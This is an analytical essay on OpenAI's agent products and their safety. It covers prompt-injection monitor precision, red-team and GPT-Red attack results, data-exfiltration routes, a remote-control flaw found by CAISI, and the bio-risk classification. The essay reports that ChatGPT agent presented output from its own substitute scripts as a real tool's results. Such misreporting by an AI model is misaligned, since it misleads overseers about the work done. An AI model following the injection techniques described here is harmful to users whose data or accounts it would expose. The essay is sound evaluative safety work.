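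The difference greatly affects how many attacks get past both layers. Suppose that an attack succeeds against the model 23% of the time and that the monitor's misses are independent of the model's failures. About 0.2% of attacks would get past both if the monitor misses 1%, and nearly 5% would if it misses 21%. The failures may not be independent, since OpenAI built both defenses around the attacks it knew. In these small tests, though, the monitor's one miss and the model's one serious failure occurred on different attacks.

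### Why most alarms would be false

Users can learn very little from the monitor's 90% precision about whether a particular alarm is real. Precision depends on how common attacks are among the screens the monitor checks, and OpenAI's test set contained many attacks.

Nobody has published how often Operator encountered real injections, but if one screen in 10,000 contained one, a million screens would include 100 attacks, and the monitor would catch 99 of them. At the false-alarm rate OpenAI measured (46 out of 13,704), it would also flag about 3,356 of the 999,900 harmless screens. The user would therefore see about 3,455 alarms, of which only 99, or about 3%, would be real.

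If attacks were ten times as common, about 23% of alarms would be real. For 90% of alarms to be real, attacks would have to be very common, appearing on about one screen in 34.

One of these false alarms became public within days of the launch, when Miles Brundage shared a screenshot that Willison reproduced. Operator had paused over the sentence "I can assist with any user request", which the user had typed as a meme caption.

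If a task takes 30 screens and the alarms are independent, the user would see a false alarm in about one task in ten. The monitor leaves the decision to the user, and a user who always presses "resume" would be right 97% of the time in this example. That gives people a good reason to stop reading the warnings, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done. But Operator's warning quoted the suspicious text, so a user who read it had something specific to judge.

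Even so, when an alarm is almost always false, the monitor's 99% recall overstates how many attacks the whole system would stop.

### ChatGPT agent did better on one test and worse on two

In February 2025, less than four weeks after Operator launched, Johann Rehberger showed that it could leak a user's private data, as Willison reported. Before ChatGPT agent's July release, OpenAI's staff and several cybersecurity firms it hired looked for this kind of leak in the new agent.

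OpenAI then compared the new agent with both versions of Operator, using scenarios from red teaming. The figures are the share of attacks that each model resisted in the visual browser:

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisting theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisting theft that requires the agent to go and fetch the data | 58% | 75% | 67% |

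ChatGPT agent was clearly better than the model it was replacing, the o3 version of Operator, at ignoring irrelevant instructions. On synthetic examples in its text browser, it ignored them or resisted data theft 99.5% of the time. But it was slightly worse than Operator at protecting data already in the conversation, and noticeably worse when the theft required further actions, failing 33% of the time compared with 25% for Operator.

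ChatGPT agent's extra tools matter most in the last test, because a connected inbox and file storage give an attacker much more to tell the agent to fetch.

The drop from 75% to 67% may be due to chance or to how the scenarios were chosen. OpenAI didn't report how many scenarios it used, and it would take roughly 250 per model to be confident that a gap of this size is real. If the red teamers found the scenarios by attacking ChatGPT agent, they would have kept the attacks that worked on it, including some that Operator happened to resist, which would make the comparison unfair to ChatGPT agent.

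All of these figures describe the model without its other protections. ChatGPT agent also had monitors, confirmation prompts, watch mode and limits on its memory and network access, so real attacks would have succeeded less often than the table suggests. It is unclear how much less often, because OpenAI gave no figures for how well ChatGPT agent's monitors and filters caught injections. It wrote that it had several and could update them rapidly. For Operator, it had published the monitor's recall, precision and false alarms.

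### OpenAI builds its own attacker

In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Operator had used a browser on OpenAI's servers, but the agent in Atlas worked inside the user's own browser, with whatever accounts were open there. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that security researchers soon manipulated it.

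OpenAI responded to this threat partly by automating its red teaming. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to write injections. This attacker model sends an injection to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would react. It then uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the injection, repeating the process several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should be able to find weaknesses sooner than they do.

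OpenAI's automated attacker found attacks that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. Some led the agent through harmful tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps. In the example OpenAI published, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on these attacks, concentrating on the ones that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve its monitors and other safeguards. It didn't publish the attacks' success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders couldn't tell how much safer Atlas had become.

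OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and advised people to keep the agent logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow instructions. The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. One important difference is that a scammer has to fool people one at a time, while an injection that works on one copy of a model will often work on all of them. But OpenAI can also retrain every copy at once.

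Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". Eriksen wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

OpenAI moved closer to this view in March 2026. It wrote in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* that filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one is like detecting a lie without knowing the context. One attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps the refunds the worker can issue, because it assumes that some customers will deceive the worker.

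ChatGPT's equivalent of the cap is a check on outgoing information. When the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the system either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks it. This check only has to detect the leak, so it can work even when the attack itself goes unrecognized. It would help less if an attacker persuaded the agent to buy the wrong thing.

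### The 2026 results

By July 2026 OpenAI had a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the company trained it alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting while still completing their original tasks. Without the task requirement, a defender could have earned rewards by refusing to do anything.

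OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers at attacking GPT-5.1 in scenarios GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red teamers. It could break nearly every model OpenAI gave it, up to and including GPT-5.5. It also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

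The gap between 13% and 84% raises doubts about OpenAI's earlier testing, because people did the red teaming that the company described for Operator and ChatGPT agent. If people missed as much on those products as they did on GPT-5.1, the agents were considerably easier to attack than the testers' reports implied.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Attacks hidden in outside content, the kind that threatens a browsing agent, succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). That is about 75 times the rate for direct attacks.

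OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the next model resisted 99.79% of hidden attacks, up from 96.23%, which is an 18-fold drop in failures. An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking AI systems, found a smaller improvement using 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools and operate computers. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed was 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

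The results probably differed because OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red, which made the internal test similar to its training, and because Gray Swan counted repeated attempts. Counting repeated attempts is more realistic, since an attacker who plants text on a busy page gets a new attempt each time an agent visits. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on one of Anthropic's models without safeguards worked 17.8% of the time, but the chance that at least one attack had worked by the 200th attempt was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

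Another OpenAI test suggests that resistance can depend heavily on the setting. It gave models a browsing task and access to a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. OpenAI treated this as a test of unwanted communication between agents and repeatedly revised it to draw out bad behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 96% of hidden attacks in the standard test, followed the board's instructions 52% of the time, while Astra never followed them.

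The gains vary by model. In October, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported OpenAI's results for another model in the GPT-6 family. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, GPT-6 Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra. Released products also continued to fail. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in June 2026 outside researchers got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to leak credentials.

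Operator's 23% and Astra's 0.21% aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI changed the tests in between and retired two older ones once recent models had nearly perfect scores. But the attacks also got harder over that period, so the improvement is real and probably large.

### Did OpenAI learn this by releasing the agents?

Most of the learning OpenAI has described took place in its own lab. The monitor's one-day improvement came from a red-teaming session, the December update to Atlas came from the automated attacker, and GPT-Red trained in simulated settings. OpenAI presented the automated attacker as a way to improve its defenses without "waiting for an attack to occur in the wild". It could probably have built much of this without releasing an agent to the public.

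OpenAI also can't rely on ordinary users to report injections. Geoffrey Fowler learned of Operator's egg purchase within minutes because a credit card app alerted him. Someone whose agent leaks a home address gets no such alert, and so has nothing to report.

Still, OpenAI did learn from the release. It wrote that real attacks had come to resemble the manipulation that con artists use on people, and that this led it to put more effort into limiting the damage. Attackers had adapted to working products, which is hard to reproduce in a lab. Outside researchers could also test the agents only because OpenAI had released them. Iterative deployment is meant to produce this kind of learning, although here it came more from security researchers and attackers than from customers.

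Iterative deployment also requires exposure to stay small while the developer learns, and OpenAI met this requirement less well. Operator's launch fit fairly well because, although some attacks got through its defenses, it had few users and could use only a browser. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent to more people and gave it more access to their data, although its model resisted data theft no better than the last Operator model, and perhaps worse. GPT-Red later successfully attacked nearly every model OpenAI tested up to GPT-5.5, so people were giving agents access to their accounts well before the models could withstand a strong attacker. The failures described here came from researchers and OpenAI's own tests, and there may have been few real thefts. But for at least a year, OpenAI seems to have released agents before it could defend them well against prompt injection.

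## What did OpenAI change between Operator and ChatGPT agent?

Between January and August 2025, OpenAI expanded access to its agents from US subscribers paying $200 a month to most of ChatGPT's paying customers. It also changed the underlying model twice and added tools that brought new risks. OpenAI had said in January that it would widen access once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale". It published test results relevant to that condition, but little about how Operator behaved in real use.

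| Date in 2025 | Change | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Operator launches with a model based on GPT-4o | Pro subscribers in the US |
| 21 February | Operator expands abroad | Pro subscribers in most countries with ChatGPT, but not the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein |
| 11 March | Operator's model becomes available through the API | Selected developers |
| 23 May | A model based on o3 replaces the GPT-4o version in Operator | The same subscribers; developers keep the older model |
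| 17 to 24 July | ChatGPT agent launches | Pro (400 messages a month), Plus and Team (40 each) |
| 8 August | ChatGPT agent reaches organizations | Enterprise and Education customers |

OpenAI first opened the preview to Pro subscribers in more countries, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and the UK, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands Operator AI* (2025). Users still had to pay for Pro, the most expensive plan.

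Deep research reached cheaper plans much faster than Operator did. OpenAI launched it two weeks after Operator, but Plus, Team, Enterprise and Education customers got deep research first, as BGR's *ChatGPT Deep Research Rolls Out To More Premium Plans* pointed out. Its lower risk may explain this. Isa Fulford, one of ChatGPT agent's developers, noted in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that deep research could only read, which limited the harm it could do. An agent that can act might buy a hundred versions of a product to make sure the user likes one.

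### Developers and a new model

The March release gave OpenAI less control over how people used the model. OpenAI ran Operator's browser itself, but in the API, the developer's software carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model produces, possibly on an ordinary computer and outside a browser. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) describes the company Luminai using the model to process applications and enroll people for a large community service organization.

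OpenAI worried about people automating spam or fraud in bulk, as well as the mistakes and bypassed restrictions that its testers looked for. It carried over Operator's checks for prompt injections and sensitive sites to warn developers, supplied a ready-made container to keep the agent separate from the rest of a computer, and expanded its monitoring for jailbreaks and large-scale misuse.

OpenAI presented these measures as part of iterative deployment, and they fit the doctrine fairly well, because OpenAI tested the risks that a new capability added and then released it to a small group. But OpenAI had anticipated these risks or found them through red teaming. It didn't attribute any of the three safeguards to what it learned during the seven weeks Operator had already been in use.

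The same is true of the model change in May. OpenAI trained the o3 version against mistakes and injections with the same data and techniques as before. Injections succeeded against the new model in 20% of the old scenarios, down from 23%, a difference of about one scenario. OpenAI wrote that the injection monitor, which it called the primary defense, "remains unchanged". It may have meant the monitor's design, since it had promised to keep updating the monitor for new attacks. Operator had been in public use for four months by then, but the addendum contains no figures from that use.

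Changing models also made the preview less informative. Operator ran on GPT-4o for four months and on o3 for eight weeks before ChatGPT agent launched with a third model. In February, Operator misread a page and gave Geoffrey Fowler the price of an internet plan as $13 a month, when it was listed as $13 less than Fowler's current plan. How often one model makes such mistakes is a poor guide to how often its successor will. Lessons about the product, such as which sites need watch mode, should carry over better.

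### Wider access in July, with new limits

Pro subscribers were due to get ChatGPT agent on the day of the launch. Plus and Team subscribers waited up to a week, until OpenAI posted on 24 July that the rollout was complete and apologized for the delay (BGR, *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*). BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* attributes the wait to demand, and customers could buy more messages, so neither the wait nor the message limits look like safety measures. OpenAI extended access to Enterprise and Education plans on 8 August, according to its *ChatGPT agent* (2025). It closed Operator's separate website a few weeks after the July launch.

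OpenAI put safety limits on the new tools. The terminal could make only GET requests, which retrieve data from a website, and only for images and certain datasets. The second limit mattered because a GET request can also send data out. For example, a hijacked agent could request a page on the attacker's site whose address contains the user's phone number. This limit made the terminal much less useful for stealing data, but the visual browser could still fill in forms on ordinary websites.

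With memory switched off, a hijacked agent could still leak the current conversation or the contents of a connected inbox, but not what the user had said in earlier chats.

Connectors were read-only, so the agent could send an email only after the user logged in through the visual browser, where watch mode applied. This design was sensible because it kept the riskiest actions where OpenAI required supervision.

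OpenAI had said it might revisit the memory, terminal and watch mode restrictions, and it had commercial reasons to do so. Users could schedule recurring tasks, such as a report every Monday morning, but an agent can't do much on a schedule if someone has to watch it. One early user quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* complained about the lack of memory, and Fulford said memory would be very important for agents. OpenAI wrote at launch that it would keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

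*ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the independent AI Agent Index, later listed memory as available and the terminal's network access as still limited. The entry also covers ordinary ChatGPT features, so it isn't clear evidence that OpenAI had restored memory for the agent.

### Did OpenAI have grounds for confidence?

OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT agent's overall risk was higher than Operator's. This is consistent with its January condition, because a company can reasonably believe that a riskier product is safe enough for wide release. But the higher risk meant that OpenAI needed more than a good record for Operator. It also needed evidence about the new tools and about what would happen with many more users.

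The test results were mixed. Confirmation rates were high, especially for payments, but the new agent refused high-stakes financial tasks less often than the o3 version of Operator and was somewhat worse at resisting data theft. The agent also passed all eight of OpenAI's tests for accidentally sharing sensitive data, but that is a small sample. An agent that failed 30% of the time would still pass all eight about 6% of the time.

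Rare failures are much harder to rule out than common ones, and they matter more as the number of users grows. Four million paying subscribers used ChatGPT agent in its peak week, around the launch, according to a source quoted by The Information. If each of them gave it one task, and one task in 100,000 went seriously wrong, there would be 40 serious failures that week. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, a developer needs to see about 300,000 tasks without a failure, while OpenAI's main test of confirmations had 607 tasks.

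A research preview could provide that kind of evidence. If 10,000 people gave Operator one task a week, they would reach 300,000 tasks in 30 weeks, slightly longer than the preview lasted. OpenAI may well have had more users than that, which would have given it a decent basis for confidence. But it didn't say how many tasks Operator had completed or how many had gone wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether it had that basis.

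The evidence on usability was weaker. During the preview, OpenAI's Yash Kumar told AARP, a US organization for older people, that Operator "fails miserably at a lot of things". ChatGPT agent was better. Casey Chu, who had worked on Operator, told Sequoia Capital that it clicked much more accurately, though it still struggled to pick dates from a calendar. One user in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* had considered Operator useless but saved $80 when the new agent compared prices. Within a few months, however, the number of paying subscribers using the agent each week fell from four million to below one million. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* attributes the drop mainly to people not knowing what the agent was for, and partly to problems with speed, reliability and security.

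### What OpenAI learned, and from whom

The best-documented lessons from Operator's users are about the product. According to Chu, a colleague analyzed their prompts, which included requests to research a trip and then book it, and found that many suited deep research. Meanwhile, deep research users often asked for access to paywalled sources, which Operator could reach once the user logged in.

Edward Sun, another of the developers, called the July launch "an iterative deployment" and said the team was excited to see what new capabilities users would find. His remark was casual, but it was about discovering uses rather than dangers. Fulford also expected the release to uncover new safety problems, and Chu said the team had a procedure for updating its monitors when new attacks appeared, much as antivirus companies do.

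Most of the safety lessons OpenAI described, including the gaps in the injection monitor, came from red teams. The clearest one from an actual user is Fowler's egg purchase. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), OpenAI promised better detection of ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask the user by default. That fits the failure, but the failure wasn't a new kind, because OpenAI already knew from its own tests that Operator skipped some confirmations. The incident also became public because it happened to a newspaper columnist, and other users may have had similar problems that nobody wrote about.

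Releasing ChatGPT agent also let outside experts attack the finished product. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access and later tested the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of the agent's computer during a session and impersonated the user on any site where they were logged in.

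OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, which is impressively fast, and the fix was a safety improvement that followed a release. But a few expert testers found the flaws, and they could probably have found them if only a thousand people had been using the product. The wide release mainly exposed more people to the flaws before they were fixed.

### The missing figures

In January, OpenAI wrote that it would carefully monitor the early rollout and use what it learned to improve safety. The most useful results to publish would have been how many times the agent made a purchase or sent a message without confirmation, how often users rejected an action, how many real prompt injections the monitor caught, and how many attacks succeeded. OpenAI gave none of these in the May addendum, the July launch post, or the July system card's discussion of mistakes, misuse and prompt injection.

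OpenAI knows how to build tests from real use. It tested Operator on jailbreaks that people had used against ChatGPT, and the July system card includes a difficult set of conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic. Both tests measured whether the model would produce forbidden content in a conversation. After six months of Operator, OpenAI could have built a similar test from tasks where the agent clicked the wrong button or failed to check with the user.

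Publishing a total count of thefts wouldn't have helped attackers much, though OpenAI had good reason to withhold the details of attacks. OpenAI could also have explained the count's limitations, since a low number might only mean that few victims noticed.

Later disclosures have mostly described particular attacks or counted users. CAISI's 50% success rate, for example, is for one attack that experts built, and doesn't measure how often criminals tried something similar. The Next Web (2026) reported in July OpenAI's estimate of combined weekly users for two newer agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work. User counts show how many people are exposed to the agents' failures, but not how often the agents fail.

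### Did competition set the timetable?

Another explanation is that OpenAI released these products when they were good enough to sell and waiting risked losing ground to rivals. Some reporting supports this. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report from November 2024 that OpenAI's executives had already told staff about a January launch, beginning with a research preview and an API for developers. Anthropic had released a similar agent by then, and Google was preparing one. OpenAI had therefore chosen the month, and decided to start with a preview, at least ten weeks ahead.

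OpenAI also had ambitious commercial goals for 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT had about 680 million weekly users, so the target was about 68 million people, nearly twice the number of paying users. OpenAI could hardly have reached it without eventually offering the agent for free. OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from agents, from about $2.8 billion to $1.4 billion. These figures show that OpenAI had a strong incentive to expand quickly, but they don't show that the incentive overrode a safety concern.

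The best evidence against this explanation is that OpenAI reportedly held Operator back while its competitors launched. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* relayed a January 2025 report by The Information that worries about prompt injection had caused the delay. Some OpenAI employees were surprised that Anthropic had released its agent with little more than advice to keep it away from sensitive data. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba criticized Anthropic's release, saying that OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. His comment suggests that OpenAI was concerned about its reputation as well as its users, but either concern could have made it more careful.

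Both accounts of January can be true. Operator launched in January, as Bloomberg had reported it would, so any long delay probably happened before November. OpenAI may have given up being first to build its monitor and confirmation prompts, then kept to a commercial schedule once it had them.

The timing of the July expansion suggests that it depended more on the new product being ready than on evidence of safety. In May, OpenAI had a version of Operator that matched or beat the old one on its agent-specific safety tests. If OpenAI had been waiting for evidence that Operator was safe enough, it could naturally have opened it to Plus subscribers then, as it had said it would. Instead, it kept Operator on the Pro plan for another eight weeks, then gave Plus subscribers a new agent with more tools and, by its own account, more risk. OpenAI may have learned something reassuring from Operator's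 users in those weeks, but the only change outsiders can see is that the new product was ready.

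## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT agent as High biological capability?

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as if it could help a novice make a biological weapon because the company's earlier models already seemed close to that point and the agent was somewhat better. It had no proof that the agent could do this. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI therefore had to have strong safeguards in place before the launch. Six months earlier, it had rated Operator's biological risk as Low.

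### How the rule changed between the launches

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical on each. For weapons, Low meant a model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines, and Medium meant it gave meaningful help to experts. High meant someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could use the model to create a known threat, or an expert could use it to develop a new one.

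OpenAI graded each model before and after adding mitigations, and could deploy it only if the grade after mitigations was Medium or below. This rule applied to Operator.

ChatGPT agent came under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI adopted in April 2025. This version dropped the Low and Medium grades. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may deploy a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

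OpenAI's old rule did not ban the release of High models outright, because it applied to the grade after mitigations. The 2023 document gives an example in which a model is High for persuasion, and OpenAI adds mitigations that bring it down to Medium and then releases it. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed refusals, monitoring and enforcement among the mitigations it used. ChatGPT agent had all of these, so it might well have met the old rule too.

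However, the new standard is vaguer. The old rule required mitigations to bring the risk down to a level that OpenAI had defined in advance. OpenAI has no comparable definition of "sufficiently", and it can consider what other companies have already released. It can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

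Although the final judgment is looser under the new version, the evidence it requires is better. Under the old one, OpenAI checked mitigations by rerunning the same capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed. Suppose a model answers 60% of dangerous questions before safety training and 2% afterwards. This shows that the model usually refuses the test questions, but not how it would respond to someone who spent weeks looking for a wording that worked, or whether OpenAI would notice and ban that person. OpenAI now has to identify the plausible ways that harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether they work.

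### Who makes the decision?

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across OpenAI, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. They also appoint the group's members and can decide without the group's participation. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

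The advisory group recommended treating the ChatGPT agent launch as High, and later found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. Outside experts and government institutes tested the system, but the framework didn't give any of them a veto, so any approval before release came from OpenAI itself.

### Operator was clumsy with biology

OpenAI tested whether Operator could use online tools to automate parts of biological laboratory or design work. Operator succeeded 1% of the time. In one task, it reached the right page of a public genetic database in all ten attempts, but never copied the start of the sequence correctly. OpenAI explained that the model had trouble reading long strings of DNA letters from screenshots, as it did with Bitcoin addresses.

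The 1% success rate may make Operator look more limited than it was. Operator succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts (40%) at three of the tasks, which OpenAI described as representative, but they can't have been typical of a set on which it succeeded only 1% of the time.

Operator's Low rating also depended on a weakness that was easy to remove. ChatGPT agent had a terminal, so it could copy a sequence exactly without reading it from an image. OpenAI had good reasons for rating Operator Low, but they had little to do with how much biology the model knew. To judge that, OpenAI relied mostly on its earlier assessment of GPT-4o, the model Operator was built on.

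The change from Low to High therefore doesn't measure six months of progress on a single scale. ChatGPT agent is better compared with o3, which belonged to the same model family and was a much stronger reasoner than GPT-4o.

### What the July tests found

For most of its biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, which it had trained not to refuse. This version shows what someone might get out of the model if every safeguard failed. The main written tests gave these results:

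| Test | Compared with earlier models | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | No better | Above the human average of 40%, as was GPT-4o |
| 108 questions on fixing faulty lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | The highest score | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions on knowledge that usually comes from hands-on experience | In the same range | Above the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |

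The ProtocolQA result shows how easily these comparisons can change. OpenAI had previously reported that o3 scored 43% on this test, just above the median of 19 PhD scientists, but it lowered o3's score after further work to remove contamination. Contamination, in which a model finds the answers online instead of working them out, is a bigger problem with an agent built to search the web.

OpenAI also had eight people from SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, test the agent. They found it roughly as capable as o3 on tasks that didn't require combining many sources, and better on tasks that did. For example, on ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

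This is suggestive, but ten questions is a tiny sample. If both models had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, ChatGPT agent would still have scored four or more about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so o3's average may have been slightly low by chance.

The agent's other results were mixed. It failed on 15 hard virology questions, as o3 had. Partway through testing, it began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, apparently because the product had changed, and it scored below o3 on two other sets of questions. It did nearly perfectly on a DNA design task that required writing code. But when it couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

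Two SecureBio virologists, who spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent, were more worried. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models did, including obscure publications, and could handle several parts of a project in one request.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They judged its knowledge to be about that of a subject matter expert, but it was less reliable when using tools.

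These experts thought the agent would mainly help people who had laboratory experience and judgment, such as graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields. An undergraduate who knew some biology would still need practical skills. The agent also made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

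This matters because OpenAI's threshold is about novices. The experts' ratings are good evidence that the agent knew a lot of biology, but much weaker evidence that a novice could use that knowledge to make a weapon.

### Does OpenAI's argument work?

As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold. It argued that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of crossing it, and that a series of improvements that each look minor can together take a model across.

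The lack of definitive evidence gave limited reassurance, because almost no result on the tests in the table would have been definitive. The tests measured answers to questions, not whether a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory. OpenAI also regards such results as a lower bound, because someone might later find a way to get more out of the model. It therefore could not reasonably wait for definitive evidence before treating the agent as High capability.

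OpenAI's claim about its earlier models is harder for outsiders to check. The framework provides for "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached High. OpenAI didn't publish these thresholds with the July results, so readers can see that the agent scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, but not whether that score met a threshold. The claim is, however, consistent with what OpenAI said before the launch. A month earlier, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

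Comparing each model only with its predecessor is a bad way to notice gradual change. If each new model scored three points higher than the last and OpenAI reacted only to a jump of ten points, the score would rise by 12 points over four releases without OpenAI ever reacting.

But the framework already has a fixed baseline, which is what a novice could do with the tools of 2021. If OpenAI could measure progress against that baseline, it wouldn't need to add up small steps. It needs this argument only because the tests are so poor at showing whether a model has reached the threshold. The argument also shows only that some model in the series will reach it, not that ChatGPT agent did. ChatGPT agent hadn't improved at all on the virology questions in the table.

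The case for precaution is that leaving out necessary safeguards could do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose OpenAI believed there was a 20% chance that the agent had crossed the threshold. Unnecessary safeguards would waste some engineering work and block some legitimate questions from biologists, whereas leaving out necessary ones might contribute to an attack that killed thousands of people. Unless the safeguards are extremely burdensome, a 20% chance is enough to justify them.

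This is a strong argument, and OpenAI was right to act on it. But it would also have been strong at 10%, or three months earlier.

### Why not o3?

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with web browsing and a tool for running code. It wrote in the system card that its Safety Advisory Group had determined that o3 did not reach High. Yet in July OpenAI described its previous models as on the cusp of High, and most of ChatGPT agent's results were close to o3's. If being on the cusp was enough to justify precaution, OpenAI should have applied it to o3 as well.

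The best reason for treating the two differently is ChatGPT agent's skill at combining sources. SecureBio thought this gave it some qualitatively new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. But deep research, which OpenAI had released in February, was already good at this. It ran on an early version of o3 optimized for browsing. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) applied the old rule, so OpenAI must have graded deep research Medium or below after mitigations. SecureBio's published comparison on the ten literature questions was between ChatGPT agent and o3, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT agent was better than deep research.

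OpenAI also treated o3 and ChatGPT agent more similarly than their ratings suggest. It had given o3 a monitor for biological risks even though it hadn't rated the model High. The monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulated test, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, although the test didn't account for people rewording blocked prompts.

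Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's safeguards were ready in July and hadn't been in April. Under the framework, the company starts building safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. By July it had spent more than a year on its biological safeguards, so calling the agent High no longer meant a long delay. OpenAI didn't give this as a reason, but it explains the timing better than the test results do.

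It would be reasonable to take precautions as soon as they become practical, but it's unclear what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards hadn't been ready. The July evidence was ambiguous enough that the advisory group could have defended either classification, and it had already defended the opposite one for o3. A rule that requires safeguards for High models gives a company a reason to find that its model isn't High, especially when the safeguards are unfinished.

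None of OpenAI's published reasoning came from Operator's six months of use. The company wrote in the framework that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but new risks of severe harm may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. So OpenAI had decided before either agent's wide release that, for biology, it couldn't rely on learning from users alone.

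### Praise, alarm and suspicion

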